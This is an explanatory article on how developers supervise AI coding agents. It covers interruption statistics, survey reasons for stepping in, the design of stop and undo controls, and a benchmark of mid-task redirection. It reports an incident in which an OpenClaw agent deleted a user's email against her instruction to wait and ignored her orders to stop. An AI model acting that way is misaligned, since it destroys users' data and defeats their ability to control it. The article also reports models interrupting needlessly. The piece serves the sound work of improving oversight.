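Anthropic's data show that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40 percent. Interruptions rise from 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users.

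Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder interprets the same figures more cautiously, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Another explanation is that experienced users' turns contain more actions, which gives them more chances to interrupt. If every action has the same chance of prompting an interruption, 84 percent more actions per turn would raise the interruption rate from 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, suggests that differences this large exist, with each prompt setting off about five actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. That difference alone would raise the rate from 5 to about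 12 percent, more than the rise Anthropic observed.

That comparison is only suggestive, because "expert" there refers to knowledge of the task's subject, not long experience with the tool. The gap is also smaller when Anthropic compares similar work, with each of the four steps from novice to expert adding about 9 percent more actions, or 41 percent in total. That would raise the interruption rate only to about 7 percent. But experienced users may also choose longer tasks, which would give them more to interrupt.

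The switch to automatic approval probably can't explain the whole rise either. Suppose experience changed only how often people used automatic approval, from 20 to 40 percent of sessions, and both kinds of session had the same number of turns. To produce the observed rise, people would have to interrupt 1 percent of turns in manual-approval sessions and 21 percent in automatic-approval sessions, a gap that seems unlikely.

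The most experienced users may also have given agents more freedom from the start. The analysis covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions was a heavy user, averaging about five a day. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, found that differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between types of work explained 2.1 percent.

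Many interruptions aren't corrections at all. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them:

| Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| They had changed the requirements | 5% |

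Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so the intervention rate can't measure the quality of supervision unless the agent and the tasks stay the same.

The figures show that some people keep paying attention after they stop approving each action, but not that experienced users catch a larger share of serious mistakes. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to count the mistakes that nobody interrupted and check whether the interruptions came before the damage.

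The figures also describe an older product. When Anthropic collected them, users had to approve actions by default, so some of the change may just reflect people adjusting their settings. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, but it doesn't appear to have published a newer interruption rate.

### What makes developers step in

The survey asked developers for their reasons directly, in August and September 2026. Of the respondents, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They could select several reasons for stepping in:

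- The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction (65 percent).
- It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent).
- It changed more than they had requested (51 percent).
- It was about to change files that it shouldn't touch (35 percent).
- It was about to run a risky or destructive command (34 percent).

The most common reasons for stepping in are problems that grow over several minutes, which a person may notice in time. Risky commands may be lower on the list because they are rarer, or because they finish before anyone sees them. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it recorded which reasons people selected, not how often each situation occurred.

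Most developers wanted agents to pause and check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code (65 percent) and when instructions were ambiguous (57 percent). Their preferences partly matched the problems that had made them intervene. Among those who had stepped in because an agent exceeded its time or budget, 63 percent wanted a check-in when a task used more resources than expected, compared with 20 percent of the others. Among those who had stepped in because an agent changed too much, 59 percent wanted a check-in when an agent departed from its plan, compared with 34 percent of the others.

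The researchers tested 70 combinations of a reason for stepping in and a type of check-in, and 14 showed a clear association. None of the 14 involved risky commands, so people who had stopped a risky command were not clearly more likely to want any particular check-in. A team that bases its check-ins only on past interventions could therefore get good protection against wasted work but little against destructive commands.

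The respondents were volunteers and don't represent developers in general. The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people answered too fast or failed other quality checks.

### Stepping in early or late

Stepping in early saves more work if the agent is wrong, but the developer then has less evidence of a mistake. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, intermediate checks saved the most time when the error came early. But an agent that seems to be going wrong may be about to fix the problem itself.

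Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, compared when people and language models step in. A small model played a student solving brain teasers. A "teacher", either a person or a larger model, saw the student's written reasoning 50 characters at a time and could keep reading or step in once with a message. Models stepped in on 94 percent of trials, after seeing an average of 24 percent of the reasoning. People stepped in on 74 percent of trials, after seeing an average of 74 percent of the reasoning.

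Many of the models' early interventions were unnecessary. On puzzles the student would have solved alone, models stepped in 72 percent of the time and people 37 percent. In a second version, teachers saw the whole solution before choosing whether and where to step in, and the models were also told whether the answer was right. The models then never stepped in on correct solutions, while people still commented on 40 percent of them, sometimes just to praise the student.

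A larger test of models alone covered 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. When the models read a solution piece by piece, they stepped in on 90 percent of the problems. About 26 percent of these interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5 percent turned a right answer into a wrong one. When the models saw the full solution and the result, they stepped in on 54 percent of the problems, usually much later, and turned a right answer into a wrong one about 1 percent of the time.

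The models that stepped in later also knew whether the student had failed, which a developer watching an agent never knows, so the study doesn't prove that waiting is better. The comparison with people involved only 50 participants and 30 brain teasers. Teachers may also let students struggle so that they learn, but a developer gains little from letting an agent struggle. Still, a model that sees only the start of the work may step in almost every time, which is a reason to be cautious about using one model to interrupt another.

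As in Horvitz's rule for asking questions, stepping in now is worthwhile for the developer if the expected loss from waiting is greater than the loss from the interruption.

Suppose a correction takes 4 minutes, and waiting another 10 minutes would add 10 minutes of rework if the agent is wrong. The developer should step in if the probability that the agent is wrong is above 40 percent. If waiting risks a deletion that takes two hours to repair, a probability above about 3 percent is enough. A quicker way to step in lowers both thresholds, which is one reason to have a pause button as well as a stop button.

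### Pause, stop, redirect and undo

These four controls do different jobs, and each has to guarantee something different.

| Control | What it must guarantee | How it could fail in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | No new action starts, and the work so far stays intact | A command that is already running keeps moving records |
| Stop | Nothing more runs, including queued tasks and background programs, and nothing restarts by itself | A script that the agent started earlier carries on |
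| Redirect | The new instruction reaches the agent before its next action and replaces the conflicting part of the plan | The agent agrees to keep the table, but its script still deletes it |
| Undo | Everything the agent changed goes back, and the developer learns what can't | The code files go back, but the database doesn't |

Pausing is a good first response when the developer suspects a problem but doesn't yet understand it. It gives them time to read the agent's work before it makes more changes that they might have to undo. The display should show whether a command is still running, because the database can keep working after the model has stopped.

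A stop has to work even if the model ignores it, so the software that runs the tool calls should refuse to run any more of them. Refusing a single command isn't enough, because agents often try another route. The stop must also last through a restart. According to *v2026.9.2* (2026), the release notes for the open-source agent OpenClaw, some interrupted tasks now resume after a restart. That is useful after a crash, but the software has to distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop.

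Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also do damage. An abrupt stop halfway through the migration may leave some customers' addresses in the old structure and others in the new one. A database transaction avoids this by saving either all of a group of changes or none.

Redirecting an agent keeps its useful work but depends on the model understanding the correction. The same release notes describe a way to correct the agent before it finishes responding, when it runs on GPT-6 Astra through a supported connection. This shortens the last part of the intervention, but the agent may still misapply the correction.

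Undo is useful when the developer notices a mistake too late, but it can't recall an email or restore a deleted table that has no backup. Anthropic had Claude review a sample of nearly a million tool calls by many kinds of agents, and Claude classified 0.8 percent as irreversible. At that rate, a session with 200 calls would include one or two. After an undo, the agent also needs to be told what changed, or it may keep writing code that relies on work that no longer exists.

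### Redirecting an agent in the middle of a task

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents respond to a new instruction during a task. They took 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop, a map and a code-hosting service, and split each request in two. The agent began with the first part and received the second about 60 percent of the way through. The second part added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. The agent needed both parts to complete the original task reliably.

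The table shows results for added requirements, calculated from the published counts. In the runs without an update, the agent never received the second message, but the researchers still judged it against the full request.

| Model | Tasks completed without the update | With the update |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
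| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% |

Interrupting the agents clearly helped, and most of the gain came within ten actions of the message. In at most five of the 165 cases, the interruption made an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed. But even the best model failed 45 percent of the time after receiving everything it needed.

The interruption may not have caused all of those failures, since an agent that had the full request from the start might also fail many of the tasks. The comparison measures how much the extra information helps, but not how much worse the agent does because it arrives late. Current agents may do better, because the strongest model tested dates from 2025.

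In one failure, a user changed the starting point while an agent was comparing walking and driving times. The agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong route. A successful agent updated the form and recalculated the route before answering.

A coding agent could make the same kind of mistake. If the developer writes "keep the leftover table", the agent may reply that it will, even though a script it wrote earlier still deletes the table. The developer should check the script as well as the reply.

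Further interruptions usually helped too. In a separate test that split the information across up to three messages, Opus completed 5 percent of tasks with no messages, 21 percent with one and 42 percent with three. DeepSeek did slightly worse with three messages than with two. The benchmark tested only messages that supplied information, so it doesn't show whether agents stop when told to.

### The agent that kept deleting email

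In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, posted that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". When it began deleting messages, she told it twice, in different words, to stop. It kept going until she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and ended its processes by hand.

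Yue said, as reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, that her inbox was too large for the model's working memory, so the software condensed the conversation and lost her instruction to wait. She had used the same routine on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble, and said this had made her overconfident.

That could explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued, because her orders to stop were new. PC Gamer (2026) offers a more likely reason they continued. OpenClaw reportedly aborts a task when the user sends the single word "stop", but Yue's screenshots show messages such as "do not do that" and longer variations on "stop", never the word alone. The software may have passed her messages to the model as ordinary conversation instead of treating them as commands.

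This account relies mostly on posts by Yue and comments by other users, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that the incident wasn't real. If it is accurate, Yue noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do while there was still email to save. Her intervention still failed, because she didn't know the command that worked and the agent didn't respond to the ones she tried.

OpenClaw's test version 2026.2.24 adds more stop commands, including "please stop", "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). A command still works only if it is the entire message, apart from punctuation at the end. Someone who writes "stop, that's the wrong inbox" would apparently still be relying on the model to follow the instruction.
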